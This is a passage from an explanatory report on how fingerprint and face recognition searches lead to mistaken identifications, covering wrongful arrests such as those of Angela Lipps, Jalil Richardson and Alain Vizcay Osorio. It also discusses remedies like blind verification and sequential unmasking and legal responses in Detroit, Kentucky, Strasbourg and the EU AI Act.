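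The 0.2% rate applies to a single comparison, but a search produces many. If the right person isn't in the database and an examiner compares all 20 candidates, the chance of at least one wrong identification is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%, before anyone verifies the result. This estimate is probably too high for most examiners, since one person made most of the errors behind the 0.2% rate and candidates lower on a list tend to be less similar.

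Hicklin and colleagues found no sign that the larger database had increased wrong identifications compared with their earlier study of IAFIS. They suggest that the precautions some agencies now take may be working. That is encouraging, but the result depends heavily on who took part, since the rate of wrong identifications would have been less than half as high without that one participant.

### What "no hit" means

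A missed match is a serious error because it can leave an offender free or deprive an innocent suspect of the best available proof that someone else was there. An examiner can miss a match by wrongly excluding the right print, or because that print never reaches the examiner.

A fingerprint search can miss someone whose prints the FBI holds. The Army took Mayfield's prints in 1989, but the FBI hadn't added older civil prints to its searchable files, so a search could not have found him if police had never arrested him. IAFIS couldn't search more than 30% of the criminal file at once, so examiners narrowed the search by details such as the finger or the ridge pattern. If they guessed wrong, they could exclude the right person. The program could also give that person a low score if a gap in the mark made it hard to count the ridges between two groups of minutiae.

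These failures may be common. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, reports a study of blind proficiency tests, which laboratories hide among real cases. The correct source appeared in the top ten search results 41.7% of the time, compared with the 53.4% expected from the quality of the marks.

If all the sources were in the database, the search missed more than half of them. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the person who left a mark is in the database. If a search with 41.7% recall finds nobody, that chance falls only to about 37%. If the mark matters to the case, a "no hit" result should therefore lead to another search, perhaps with different minutiae or newer software.

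Archie Williams waited decades for a successful fingerprint search. In 1983 a Louisiana jury convicted him of raping and stabbing a woman in her Baton Rouge home the year before. She had identified him as her attacker, but fingermarks from the scene weren't his. The marks proved little on their own, since an innocent visitor could have left them. His lawyers at the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions, spent years trying to get the marks compared with a national database.

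In March 2019 a search led to Stephen Forbes, who had committed other rapes in the area and died in prison in 1996. A court freed Williams that month after about 36 years in custody. The police had held the decisive evidence since before the trial, but nobody could use it to identify who had been in the house until someone agreed to run the search.

A search for the defence can also produce close non-matches, which could implicate another innocent person. Forbes's history of similar attacks nearby was strong independent evidence for the match. In Mayfield's case, the FBI looked for such evidence for weeks and found none.

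### Hiding the answer until the examiner has one

Some examiners propose removing the scores and shuffling the candidates to counter the effect of list position. This should reduce the errors that Dror's team found, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the Mayfield error. Green picked Mayfield's print from fourth place on the list because it looked so much like the mark.

A second remedy, linear sequential unmasking, is better suited to Green's mistake. Dror and several colleagues proposed it in 2015. The examiner first studies the mark alone and records which features she sees and how clear they are. She then looks at a candidate's print. She may change her mind afterwards, but she must keep the original record and explain each change. She receives information about the case last, and only if she needs it.

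Green, by contrast, told investigators that when he compared prints, he ignored what he had recorded for the search and looked at the mark afresh. Under sequential unmasking, he would have had to justify changing five of the seven features he had recorded, each time in a way that made the mark look more like Mayfield's print. The Inspector General thought that documenting the clear features beforehand would probably have prevented the circular reasoning.

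Withholding information about the case from examiners also has some experimental support. In 2006 Dror and David Charlton gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had judged before, this time telling them that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. The study shows that such information can change a judgment, but its six examiners are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens.

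The third remedy, which the FBI's international panel recommended, is blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. Wieners said that since becoming a unit chief in 2001, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful, but the verifiers may also have been reluctant to contradict them.

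Blind verification works only if the verifier can't guess the answer. If a laboratory sends her nothing but identifications, she will soon realise that every pair is supposed to match. The laboratory needs to mix in exclusions and inconclusive comparisons, which takes more time but would also catch some missed matches. Even then, two examiners might independently mistake the same close non-match for a match. A laboratory could reduce this risk by giving the verifier several similar prints to compare with the mark, instead of only the one her colleague chose.

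### Should examiners ignore the computer's ranking?

One reasonable objection to hiding rank and score is that they contain real information. *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* cites a neural network method that put the correct source first for 84.5% of the marks in a standard test set. An examiner who starts at the top of such a list will usually find the right person on the first comparison. With a shuffled list of 20, she will need between ten and eleven comparisons on average. Hiding rank and score to avoid bias could therefore slow the work and tire examiners more.

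One problem with showing an examiner a candidate's score and rank is that she is likely to count this information twice. The score measures how well the minutiae correspond, which is much the same thing she is about to judge by eye. If a high score makes her more confident in what she sees, she is treating one resemblance as two pieces of evidence. Rank is less informative than score, because somebody always comes first, even if the right person isn't in the database.

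The examiner can also still use a hidden score by looking at it after she records her own conclusion. A large disagreement would be a reason to check again. The delay is harder to avoid. In an emergency such as the Madrid bombings, a laboratory could let the first examiner work down the ranked list to get a quick lead, then give the verifier the same candidates in random order, without scores or the first examiner's answer.

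## Face recognition and the arrest of people who were elsewhere

A face search works much like the fingerprint search that led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield. An officer submits a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a list of numbers describing it, and compares this with the templates of stored photographs, such as mugshots, driving licence photos or social media pictures. It then returns a candidate list of the people whose templates are closest.

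Fingerprint examiners compare prints for a living, but many people who use face searches have no training in comparing faces. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. In the two cases below, police arrested people who had been hundreds of miles away at the time of the crime, even though an ordinary record placed each of them elsewhere.

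### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one fake card through Clearview AI, a commercial program that searches billions of pictures copied from the internet. The program returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away.

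West Fargo police gave the result to Fargo police, who had asked for it. West Fargo police told MPR News that they didn't seek charges in their own case because they lacked the evidence to charge anyone (*Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also used the banks' surveillance pictures in its search. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later pointed out that the person using a fake ID isn't necessarily the person in its photograph.

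At best, the search could identify the face on the card, but the detectives took it to show who had stood at the bank counter. If the thief had copied Lipps's picture from social media, the software may have found the right face, and the only error was assuming that Lipps had been at the bank. If the card showed somebody else, the match was wrong too. It's unclear which happened.

The detective, Lucas Heck, seems to have compared the result with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Fargo police told CNN that they had also taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI", but Sottile found it unclear what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes (*Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). A judge signed a warrant on 1 July. Most of the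 dates below come from a police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee while she is babysitting for a neighbour | 0 |
| 30 October | The jail in Fargo takes her in | 108 |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn, by their own account, that she is in the local jail | 144 |
| 12 December | Evidence of her alibi reaches Fargo police | 151 |
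| 19 December | Fargo police interview her | 158 |
| 23 December | The detective, the prosecutor and the judge agree to dismiss the charges | 162 |
| 24 December | The jail releases her | 163 |

News reports put Lipps's time in custody at four, five or six months. The police dates give 163 days, or five months and ten days, and match her own figure of 108 days in the Tennessee jail. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved probation violations from an unrelated matter. The Fargo warrant therefore accounts for the 55 days in North Dakota but possibly only part of the 108 days in Tennessee.

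Bank records cleared Lipps. Jay Greenwood, her defence lawyer in North Dakota, asked for them and found that she had been buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the thief was in Fargo. A card purchase isn't a perfect alibi, since somebody else can use the card, but it gave the police something definite to check. They could have asked about it before they applied for the warrant. Lipps says that nobody interviewed her in Tennessee.

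The police position changed within a week. On 17 March 2026 Zibolski complained that news reports lacked context and said the process had "a number of checks and balances". On 24 March he admitted that his department should have sent the surveillance pictures to the state's intelligence centre, whose staff are trained in face recognition. When detectives later did, the centre returned other potential suspects. Zibolski apologised for the damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) describes a temporary order that requires a commander to approve each case and restricts searches to state and federal agencies.

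Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million on 15 September 2026. In her complaint, she argues that she doesn't look like the woman in the footage, who lacked Lipps's neck tattoo, and that no witness from the banks identified her. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city and Heck deny that he presented the match as a positive identification or failed to investigate further, and they claim immunity. But the city acknowledges that its police had no written policy or in-house training on face recognition. No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet.

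### Jalil Richardson and the 85% match

On 2 April 2025 a man paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park in Jacksonville, Florida, and learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. The police had surveillance video of the sale and a copy of the seller's fake ID. Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026) reports that a deputy ran the surveillance images through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and says he had never been to Florida.

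The police then showed photo lineups to the buyer and, separately, to his brother, who had been at the sale. Both picked Richardson. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest.

Richardson's lawyer gave the police time sheets showing that Richardson was at work in Charlotte when the thief sold the car. The time sheets didn't satisfy the police or the prosecutors. The charges lasted until May 2026, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed against the same sheriff over a different arrest.

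Reports of Richardson's time in jail range from "more than 50 days" to "nearly three months" because the shorter figure leaves out his time in North Carolina. He spent 33 days in jail there and 53 in Jacksonville, 86 in total, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. If he left jail when prosecutors dropped the charges, officers must have arrested him ten or eleven months after the sale, which gave them plenty of time to find out where he worked.

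In Lipps's case, nobody looked at the exculpatory record for months. In Richardson's, the police saw the time sheets but didn't change their minds. They had reason to be cautious, because a colleague can clock in for somebody who isn't there, but they could have phoned the employer or asked whether the workplace had cameras. It's unclear whether anybody did. The time sheets may have looked weak because they contradicted the software and two witnesses, which appeared to be three separate sources.

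The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and denies that it was the deciding factor. A year earlier, Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of another case that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The lineups were the only other investigative step that Reason could find in Richardson's case. Richardson does not appear to have sued.

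### Why the witnesses picked the wrong man

Waters was talking about Robert Dillon, whom the ACLU represents. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The Sheriff's Office ran a face search and reported a "93% match" with Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. The police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. His lawsuit still appears to be pending, so this account is largely based on allegations.

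The manager should have been a good witness, since she had told the police that the man was a regular customer she had seen several times. Dillon says he had never been to the town. Her memory may have faded in the two months before the lineup, but a simpler explanation for her mistake is that the software had searched for somebody who looked like the man she remembered.

Normally, the police put a suspect in a lineup because of evidence other than his looks, such as a neighbour's report of seeing him drive the stolen car. They place his photograph among fillers, which are photographs of people they know to be innocent who look roughly like him. If he is innocent too, there is no particular reason for him to resemble the offender more than the fillers do, and a witness who guesses will pick him from a lineup of six about one time in six.

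A face search removes that protection. The suspect is there because he resembles the offender, while the fillers are there because they resemble the suspect, so he will usually be the closest to the offender of the six. The table shows how much this can matter. It assumes that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and that there was a 10% chance that the suspect was guilty before the lineup. (All the percentages are invented.)

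| | Suspect found by other evidence | Suspect found by a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a witness picks him if he is guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a witness picks him if he is innocent | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that he is guilty after one witness picks him | 40% | 14% |
| Chance that he is guilty after two witnesses pick him | 80% | 20% |

In the left column, each identification multiplies the odds of guilt by six. In the right column, it multiplies them by only one and a half, because witnesses pick an innocent lookalike nearly as often as they would pick the offender. The last row is also correct only if the witnesses err independently. A man who looks enough like the thief to fool one brother will probably fool the other, so even 20% is too high.

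Richardson also complains that the other men in his lineup looked nothing like him. If he is right, a witness who remembered only a rough description could have picked him by elimination.

According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knew of in July 2026. These cases show that a lineup is a poor safeguard against a mistaken face recognition match, but not how often such lineups go wrong, since the list contains only failures.

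The police could make lineups fairer by running the same probe image through the same software and choosing fillers who closely resemble the offender but were dead or in prison when the crime happened. An innocent suspect would then look little more like the offender than the fillers do. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka) proposes adding such faces to the software's candidate list too. At present, every face on that list belongs to a possible suspect, so nobody can tell when an examiner is guessing.

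### What remains without the flag

*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes a test that any officer could apply. The officer removes from the case file the name the software suggested and everything that depends on the resemblance, including lineups, then asks what reliable evidence still connects that person with the crime.

| | What police are known to have added | What remains without the resemblance | What pointed the other way |
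|---|---|---|---|
| Lipps | A comparison with her other photographs | Nothing that police have made public | Card purchases in Tennessee |
| Richardson | Two lineup identifications | Nothing that police have made public | Time sheets from Charlotte |
| Dillon | One lineup identification | Nothing, by his account | No sign of his vehicles in the county, and a suspect who was a local regular |

Evidence can pass this test of independence even if the police found it by following the lead. If they had gone to Richardson's home and found forged papers for the car, the papers would count, since they would incriminate him whatever he looked like. A second officer who agrees that two photographs look alike adds much less, because he is judging the same resemblance that the software measured, though he may catch an obvious mistake. Detroit's police have had to follow a similar rule since a 2024 settlement.

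One weakness of the test is that it covers only evidence against the suspect. If Richardson had lived in Jacksonville and once worked for the car's owner, the police would have had some independent evidence against him, but he might still have been at work during the sale. The police should therefore also identify and check a record that would show where the suspect was at the time.

In Dillon's case, the lead investigator did request data from number-plate cameras, and an analyst found no trace of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the crime or the days on either side. The ACLU says the investigator left this out of his warrant application. This was fairly weak evidence by itself, because the cameras don't cover every road and Dillon could have borrowed a car. But the application also left out that the suspect was a regular customer and that Dillon lived 300 miles away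 in Fort Myers. A judge who knew all three facts might well have asked how someone who lived that far away could be a regular customer.

### What 85% measures

An "85 percent match" means only that two face templates are similar on a scale that the software's makers chose, though people may take it to mean an 85% chance that the software has found the right person. Some programs give scores out of 100 and others out of 1,000, and each calculates them differently.

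To turn a score into a probability, an investigator would need to know at least how often two photographs of the same person score that high, how often photographs of two different people do, and how many strangers are in the database. FACES, a Florida police system, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose that each shows a different person and that one stranger in a million scores 85 or more against a particular surveillance still. (These assumptions are invented, and it's unclear which database the deputy searched in Richardson's case.) About 38 strangers would then score at least 85. If the thief is in the database and also scores at least 85, a person chosen at random from this group has roughly a one in 40 chance of being the thief. If the thief isn't in the database, the chance is zero, even though the strangers' scores are the same.

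The candidate at the top of the list is more likely to be the right person than the others, but his score alone doesn't show how much more likely. The other scores would help. If the next candidate scored 84, there is little reason to prefer the first. The ACLU believes the sergeant who reported Dillon's 93% never told the investigator how many candidates the search had returned or what they scored.

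A score from a poor picture is also less reliable. In Dillon's case, the ACLU believes the sergeant searched with photographs an officer had taken of a computer screen showing the footage. The photographs were blurred, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

### An experiment with random scores

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether such a score changes what people see. They recruited 149 American adults online to act as face examiners. Each participant saw a security camera picture of an armed robber beside three candidates with scores of 98, 90 and 84. The scores were assigned at random, and the candidates were lookalikes from the internet, all presumably innocent.

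Participants rated how much each candidate's face resembled the robber's on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores attached to the candidates were meaningless, but they influenced these ratings. Faces with a score of 98 got an average rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for a score of 90 and 3.20 for 84.

But the scores had no clear effect on whom people identified. Of the 110 who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the candidate with a score of 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84. With 110 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that a high score makes people pick the wrong face.

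In a second task, which 148 of the participants completed, the candidates had short biographies instead of scores. The researchers again assigned these at random. Among the 84 people who picked somebody, the choices were:

| Biography | Share who picked this candidate |
|---|---|
| Convicted of similar crimes | 51.2% |
| Already in prison when the robbery happened | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 22.6% |

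The effect of the criminal record is a clear case of contextual bias. The middle row is more relevant to Lipps and Richardson, because about 22 people picked the candidate who was in prison even though this perfect alibi was printed next to his photograph. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but missed the date. Real officers could easily make the same mistake with a suspect's file.

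The difference between the tasks is hard to interpret. The first task used only White faces and the second only Black faces. Most participants were White, and people find it harder to recognise faces of another race. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked afterwards which of six statements about the candidates were true.

The experiment also did not test the people a score may influence most, such as judges. Participants could compare the faces for as long as they liked, but a judge who reads "93% match" in a warrant application may not compare any faces and so has to rely on the number.

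### Would trained examiners do better?

Professional face examiners probably make fewer wrong identifications than ordinary people, but they still make many errors. In earlier studies that Stewart and Kukucka cite, professionals were wrong about 30% of the time on average in simulated searches, though individuals varied widely. The images in those studies were better than most police have. In Stewart and Kukucka's first task, 74% of participants wrongly identified somebody, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because none of the lists in that task contained the right person.

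Some studies have found that professionals are more cautious than novices about declaring a match. Their caution would protect people such as Richardson, though it may also lead them to miss more offenders. The benefits of training seem small and inconsistent. Experience helps only people who find out when they were wrong, and detectives often don't find out.

Skill at comparing faces is also no guarantee against bias. According to Stewart and Kukucka, only one study has directly compared how bias affects experts and novices, Claire van den Eeden's experiment with crime scene investigators and students. Misleading information affected both groups about equally. The experiment was about searching a house, so it's indirect evidence. But in Dror's study of candidate lists, rank influenced fingerprint examiners, who have far more training than most users of face searches. The precautions proposed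 for fingerprints, such as hiding scores until the examiner has recorded a decision, would work for faces too.

### Eight wrong alerts in Western Australia

Police also use face recognition live to look for people who are already wanted. Cameras scan everyone who passes, and the software alerts an officer if a face is similar enough to one on a watchlist. In 2026 the police in Western Australia reported that they had scanned more than 905,000 faces in a trial and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. They gave the rate of incorrect alerts as 0.0009% of faces scanned.

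This is correct, and it's the right figure for a passer-by who wonders how likely the cameras are to pick her out by mistake, which is about one in 113,000 per scan. But an officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. Eight of the 209 alerts were wrong, which is 3.8%, or about one in 26.

The share of alerts that are wrong, like the precision of the threat detector, depends on how rare the targets are. If only a tenth as many wanted people walked past, about 29% of alerts would be wrong, but the published rate would still be 0.0009%.

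Neither figure measures how often the software misses people on the watchlist. The police could estimate this by having officers who are on the watchlist walk past the cameras and counting how many the software fails to recognise.

An error rate of 3.8% seems acceptable if an alert leads only to a short conversation in which the officer can check the person's identity. The Western Australian police tell their officers that an alert alone isn't grounds for an arrest. The rate doesn't apply to searches like the one that led to Lipps, because live alerts involve a limited watchlist and a person who is present to be checked. The officers who arrested Lipps could confirm her identity, but that didn't show whether she had robbed a bank.

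### What police gain

Live face recognition finds wanted people. The Western Australian police reported 79 arrests in the first three months of their trial. In Britain, the Home Office links 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 to the Metropolitan Police's use of it. These are the governments' own figures, and they don't show how many of these people the police would have found anyway or how many were guilty. Still, 201 of the 209 Australian alerts were apparently correct, and officers watching a crowd could hardly memorise a long watchlist.

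It's harder to judge the value of searches for unknown offenders. British police run more than 25,000 a month on their national database, which suggests they find them useful, but that figure doesn't show how many searches led to correct identifications. The best argument for these searches is that they can produce a lead when nothing else has. In Dillon's case, the investigator had already looked through booking photographs and the local sex offender register and sent the man's picture to other agencies. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* quotes Lipps's lawsuit, in which a West Fargo police captain calls face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort".

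I think this argument is sound but limited, and it also explains why the errors can be so serious. If police turn to a face search when they have no other evidence, they will often have nothing to check the result against. They are then less likely to catch a wrong identification than if they already knew the offender's car, phone or friends.

Used properly, the technology might even have helped Lipps. The state's intelligence centre found other potential suspects once it had the surveillance pictures. If Fargo's detectives had sent the pictures in June 2025, they might have had several names to investigate and less reason to settle on Lipps.

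### How many wrongful arrests?

In April 2026, the ACLU counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed mistaken face searches. By July its count was 15, including Lipps, Richardson and Dillon. In late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at at least 16.

All of these are minimum figures, because some cases take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 for a fraud in Maryland, a state her lawyers say she had never visited. Her case became public only in April 2026. If other cases take as long, many arrests from the past few years are still missing from the count.

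Some wrongful arrests based on face recognition may never become publicly known. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU says that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording that they used AI, in which case a defendant may not know there was a face search to challenge. Courts can also order the police to erase the records of a wrongful arrest. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that a judge made such an order for another man whom Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested. Erasing the records helps him but makes the error harder for others to find.

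The count is also skewed towards people with good alibis. Lipps had used her bank card and Richardson had clocked in at work. Someone who was home alone and bought nothing would have a much harder time proving that the software was wrong, and might accept a plea bargain instead.

People can also disagree about which cases belong on the list. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office would presumably leave Richardson off, since it denies that face recognition decided his arrest. But even a complete and undisputed list wouldn't give an error rate. Calculating one would require a count of all arrests that followed a face search, including the correct ones, and nobody appears to have made that count.

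## What courts and laws require before a flag can be acted on

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone just because face recognition software identified him. The case began in August 2024, when a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence. The teller thought his driving licence was fake and refused, and he left.

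Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a clear still from the bank's cameras through the software. It returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name, and Kilmer concluded that Osorio was the man at the bank. In the pictures filed with the court, the two men have different features, haircuts and skin tones, and the only similarity is that both are Black men with facial hair.

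Osorio lived in Nebraska. Officers arrested him in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody before getting bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the other man presented the cheque. Like Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson, he had been hundreds of miles away.

### What the Kentucky judge decided

Osorio sued Kilmer, who asked for judgment before the two sides had exchanged any evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith denied the request. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

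A warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest, but not if he knowingly or recklessly made misleading statements to get it and the rest of his application wouldn't have justified an arrest. Kilmer swore that he found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video, but he didn't mention AI. Without the passage about the mugshot, the application described a crime but contained nothing to connect Osorio with it.

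Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. He argued that no earlier court had ruled against relying on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that earlier rulings on unreliable evidence and recklessly false statements had clearly established the right, and that the misconduct was obvious anyway. He imagined a detective walking down a street and asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by had robbed a bank. He conceded that face recognition is probably more reliable, but said that trusting it without question isn't very different in principle.

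Comparing face search software to a toy that picks people at random leaves out one danger. The software picks people who look like the offender, so a quick look at the suspect may seem to confirm a mistaken match, whereas it would usually expose a random pick as a mistake.

Kilmer cited a case in which an officer was not held liable for failing to check information from an FBI file. Meredith thought failing to check the FBI's work was materially different from failing to check AI's. But the FBI was wrongly certain that a fingerprint was Brandon Mayfield's, which suggests the difference is smaller than Meredith assumed.

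Meredith had to treat Osorio's allegations as true, so Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still get immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough, because Osorio alleges there was none.

Florence's police already had a policy that a face match couldn't establish probable cause without further investigation. The statute published by FindLaw required a statewide model policy by January 2024. Under the version from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a search result is likewise only a lead. These rules didn't prevent Osorio's arrest, but after the ruling, an officer who ignores them could have to pay damages.

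### Detroit's rules on lineups and warrants

An officer who adds a lineup to a face search match may be in a much stronger legal position. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a face search returned her photograph and a carjacking victim picked her from a lineup. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Judge Judith Levy found the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's claim in August 2025. Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer wasn't immediately aware of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

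That last point gives officers little reason to look for such evidence before an arrest. The decision also gives weight to a lineup in which the suspect appeared because software had found her similar to the offender. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls such a lineup "rigged".

Detroit has since stopped making arrests this way. In June 2024 it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting after a face search. The new rules are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce them for four years.

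| Step | What Detroit requires |
|---|---|
| Running a face search | A still image, and reasonable suspicion that the search will help to investigate a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| Reporting a lead | Agreement between two examiners and a supervisor |
| Holding a photo lineup | An independent basis, supported by reliable evidence, for believing that the suspect committed the crime, and no picture derived from the face search |
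| Showing the photographs | An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows them one at a time, without mentioning face recognition |
| Making an arrest or requesting a warrant | Independent reliable evidence in addition to the lead and any lineup identification, and written approval from two commanding officers |

These rules would have prevented Richardson's arrest if, as it appears, the police had only the match and the two lineup identifications. Detroit officers couldn't have run the searches that led to Osorio and Lipps, because fraud isn't on the list of crimes.

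The examiners must also record how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. If a man has six mugshots on file and only one appears among the candidates, the software may have responded to the lighting or angle of that picture, and the absence of the other five is a reason to doubt the match. The officer in charge must give these records to the prosecutor if anyone is charged, so a defence lawyer may see them.

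Detroit tells officers to avoid lineup fillers who look too much like the suspect, including people found by face recognition. This rule conflicts with the idea of using face recognition to choose fairer fillers. It does less harm in Detroit than it would elsewhere, since police there can't put someone in a lineup based on looks alone.

Before an arrest, officers complete a form on their further investigation, with boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint match, phone records, social media and witness statements. The form is meant to show probable cause and has no box for evidence that the suspect may be innocent. Phone records might reveal an alibi, but an officer who found a witness against the suspect could complete the form without checking where the suspect had been.

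The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. If there was no independent evidence for an arrest or warrant, the police had to tell the prosecutor. The audit could uncover old mistakes like Williams's arrest, but not cases in which a face search failed to return the real offender.

### ByLock and the step from a connection to a crime

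Turkish courts treated use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as near-automatic proof of guilt. The authorities said the app was for members of the movement led by the cleric Fethullah Gülen, which they blamed for the attempted coup of July 2016 and classed as an armed terrorist organisation. Investigators identified users from the app's server data and from internet logs of connections to its servers. They used log analysis rather than AI, but courts still had to interpret the resulting list of names.

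Some people on the list had never used ByLock. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that other apps, including one for prayer times, had redirected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their users' knowledge. When someone opened such an app, it contacted a ByLock server in the background. The phone company recorded a real connection, which was wrongly taken to mean that the phone's owner had used ByLock.

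Checking whether each person had a ByLock account could have exposed many of these errors, because a redirected phone would have left a connection but no username. The figure of 11,480 covers only the phone numbers that prosecutors attributed to redirection. It doesn't include other mistakes, such as blaming a subscriber for a relative's use of the phone.

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, was sentenced in 2017 to six years and three months for membership of an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because the courts found that he had used the ByLock app, which he denied. In September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* that his conviction had breached the ban on punishment without law. Turkish law required knowledge and intent for this offence, but the courts had in effect presumed both from his use of the app.

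The Grand Chamber also found Yalçınkaya's trial unfair because he hadn't been able to examine the raw ByLock data and the Turkish courts hadn't properly answered his request for an independent examination. It found a third violation in the use of his trade union membership as supporting evidence. The judges accepted that using ByLock might suggest some connection with the movement, but they objected to the Turkish courts skipping the remaining steps to a conviction. That objection would apply even if the list of users were perfect, so it goes further than the Kentucky ruling, which is about a wrong match.

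About 8,500 similar applications were pending in Strasbourg at the time, and Turkey had identified around 100,000 ByLock users. After the judgment, a Turkish court had to retry Yalçınkaya, and it convicted him again in September 2024. In July 2025, in *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye*, the European Court found that Turkey had violated the same two rights, to a fair trial and to no punishment without law, in the cases of 239 more people.

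### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent overreliance. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, which covers searching a database for a face from a security camera. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, reject their output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

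Nobody may act on a biometric identification match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. But this rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception could remove the safeguard in the cases where a mistake can put someone in jail.

Verification by two people isn't always a strong safeguard, as the Mayfield error showed. The Act requires separate verification, which would be much more useful if authorities interpreted this as blind verification.

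The Act has another rule for searches after the event, such as comparing a recording with mugshots. The police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output. This would clearly forbid an arrest like Osorio's, but if a witness then picks the same man from a lineup, the police no longer rely "solely" on the software, even though the witness is judging the same resemblance. Detroit's wording closes this gap by requiring evidence other than the software match and the lineup.

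These searches will also need approval from a judge or another independent authority within 48 hours. However, the police won't need approval to initially identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Many searches like the one that led to Osorio would probably be exempt.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply to police uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A similar ban on adverse decisions based solely on live face recognition has applied since February 2025.

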